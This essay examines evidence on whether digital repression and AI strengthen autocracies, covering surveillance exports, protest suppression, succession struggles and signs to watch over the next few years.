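It is sensible to start by assuming that technology that spreads information favors neither autocrats nor citizens. That assumption seems less convincing for armed drones, since citizens can download a language model but can't acquire a fleet of armed drones. If Amodei is right about where the greatest danger lies, the history of social media is a poor guide to it.

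### Have digital tools kept regimes in power so far?

Frantz and colleagues tested this on autocracies from 2001 to 2017, using an index of digital repression that combines experts' ratings of six practices. Only one, monitoring social media, gathers information on what people say. The others are censoring social media, shutting it down, replacing it with state-controlled versions, filtering the internet, and shutting down the internet. A government that shuts down the internet scores higher on the index even though it learns less about its people.

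Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with each other and found that those scoring one unit higher on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. Since the average risk is 3.7%, a drop of that size would raise the average lifetime from 27 years to about 42. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

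The comparison is also flawed because secure regimes can better afford the technology. A rich government with a united elite can buy filters and train a cyber police force, but it would probably have lasted without them. The researchers adjusted for income and technical capacity, but nobody has a good measure of how united an elite is.

They therefore also checked whether the same regime became less likely to collapse when it increased its digital repression. The effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. This comparison is fairer but still imperfect. Governments often buy such tools when they are already in trouble, which could hide a real benefit, and 41 collapses is a small sample.

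The evidence on protest is stronger. When a regime increased its digital repression by one unit, the chance of at least one protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. Cambodia's government temporarily blocked Facebook in 2013 and later set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch the internet. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government had also used brute force against the protesters. Across all the regimes, more digital repression went with more torture and political killing, so it seems to have supplemented violence rather than replaced it.

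*Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023), a newer study of 151 countries from 1990 to 2020, reports that growing internet access led to more protests in non-democracies before 2010 but not afterwards. Mobile subscriptions still had a small positive effect. The study attributes the change to governments learning to control the internet. Another possibility is that the first people to get online in a country are the most likely to protest, so later users add few protesters.

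These studies suggest that digital repression reduces protest somewhat, but its effect on regime survival remains uncertain. Their data predate today's language models, and none of the studies measures how well a ruler understood public opinion. They are also weak evidence about the future Amodei describes, in which machines replace soldiers, because no regime in the data had tried that.

### Selling the tools to weaker states

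Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that the Stasi had one spy for every 66 East Germans. Few dictatorships could build such an organisation, but now they can buy surveillance equipment and train a few officials to use it, sometimes at seminars that China sponsors. By 2019 the Chinese technology company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. Yilmaz, Mamouri and colleagues found in *Authoritarian Diffusion in the Cyberspace* that both Chinese and Western firms had helped Egypt build its system of digital control.

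Autocracies also invest in each other's networks. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg argue in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* that a ruler who cannot afford to expand the internet may fear losing control of it to foreign investors, and that money from another autocracy solves both problems. When an authoritarian investor owns most of an internet provider, the host government can monitor and censor users much more easily, according to the University of St. Gallen's *How dictators help each other control the internet*.

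Governments copy each other's methods as well as buying equipment. Freedom House reports that in May 2025 Cambodia issued plans to route all internet traffic through government-controlled points, following similar moves in China, Iran and Russia.

Carrozza and colleagues think these exports matter most in countries that are only starting to become autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same surveillance capability. It may work less well there, since a camera that recognises a dissident is of little use if no officer responds to the alert. But it could still help an elected president who wants to frighten journalists before the next election.

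Such a president may not need to import a system. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that systems in democracies as well as autocracies had features that enable authoritarian practices, such as police use of data collected for other purposes. A would-be autocrat could inherit a working system and remove whatever safeguards it had.

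Importing AI tools may also make a ruler more dependent on foreign suppliers, even as he depends less on his citizens. Pan pointed out to Truex that if other autocracies run their surveillance on Chinese models, the Chinese government could keep the technology for itself, and American companies could cut off theirs too. A government can keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, but it would still need chips and repairs.

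### What perfect monitoring would leave in place

A ruler who knew exactly what every citizen thinks would still die and need a successor. Joseph Torigian, a historian who has studied power struggles in China and the Soviet Union, said in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) that Chinese officials had to manage their relationship with a leader who was suspicious of them and kept changing his mind. He said conflicts at the top were not contests between policy platforms.

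A system that recorded everything a possible heir said would give the leader more reasons for suspicion. When he died, the candidates to replace him would compete for control of the system, because whoever held it could read the others' messages. Medicine that greatly extended the ruler's life could postpone this struggle, a possibility that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes from Caplan. But a regime can survive a fight over succession, as the Chinese and Soviet parties did several times, although their policies changed a great deal.

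Coups would remain possible too, not least because the official who maintains the record of everyone's opinions could delete his own name.

Monitoring at home would not stop a ruler from starting a war he cannot win. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes the ruler safer for now but gives him more to lose if he later falls from power, presumably because he has made more enemies. He therefore chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence, and they are worse at stopping a disastrous idea. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

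In this model, AI that strengthens repression would also lead to worse decisions. A ruler who trusted a flawed monitoring system would be in even more danger, because he would make mistakes with more confidence. If the system showed 90% support for a war, he might call up a million men before finding out that most of them had only pretended to support it.

AI could also break this cycle by giving the ruler an adviser that is both competent and loyal. Amodei worries about this, and imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that would help a government with strategy. It would help only if the ruler accepted bad news from it, and an official in charge of the system might adjust it to make its advice more welcome.

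Detecting a fiscal crisis would be easier than surviving it, because a ruler can know exactly what each pensioner is owed and still be unable to pay. If AI made the state rich, this problem would shrink, but the same technology might put large numbers of people out of work. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that the number of redundant and disaffected citizens will grow. With that wealth, the ruler could afford to support them, but he would have less reason to do so if he no longer needed their labour or feared their protests.

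Some grievances would remain because the ruler does not intend to address them. He might know that 60% of the country wants him to resign, or that a minority wants its own schools and courts. With more accurate measurement, he would know how much force he needed to keep refusing. His ability to keep using that force would again depend on the people or machines that carried out his orders.

### What to look for in the next few years

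Counting collapses will not soon show whether AI makes autocracies last longer, because too few occur. The data from 2001 to 2017 imply about 65 autocracies at any one time, so at the past rate of collapse about 12 would fall in five years. If AI cut the risk by a third, about eight would fall, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four.

Researchers could learn more by comparing countries that received a surveillance package with similar countries still waiting for one. If protest fell in the first group and its governments also survived economic crises more often, there would be stronger evidence that the tools help autocracies last. If protest fell but governments collapsed as often as before, the tools would seem to suppress a sign of instability without reducing the instability itself.

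Changes in government budgets may show sooner than revolutions whether AI is freeing autocrats from depending on people. Amodei's and Kulveit's warnings would look more accurate if autocracies started to employ far fewer soldiers and police, collected most of their revenue from AI companies, and cut spending on schools without a political backlash. The clearest evidence for Amodei's fear would be a government that put down a mass uprising with autonomous weapons after its human forces had refused to do so. If rulers kept hiring more police and buying more loyalty, AI would not yet have freed them from that dependence.

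An uprising that surprised a heavily monitored regime could be evidence that AI does not make autocracies last longer, as could insiders using the regime's surveillance system to overthrow the ruler. Frequent court victories by citizens who had used AI to uncover corruption would support the optimistic view that AI helps people hold the government to account, especially if the officials involved lost their jobs. A long period of calm would be harder to interpret, because people may be content, afraid or waiting for others to act first.

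A succession may be the most informative event. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are both in their seventies, and each leads a state that watches its people closely. If one of them died and a successor took over with the security services intact and no purge, autocracy would have passed the test that Caplan thought most important. If rival factions instead used the surveillance system against each other, that would suggest that better technology had made the struggle for power more dangerous for everyone at the top.
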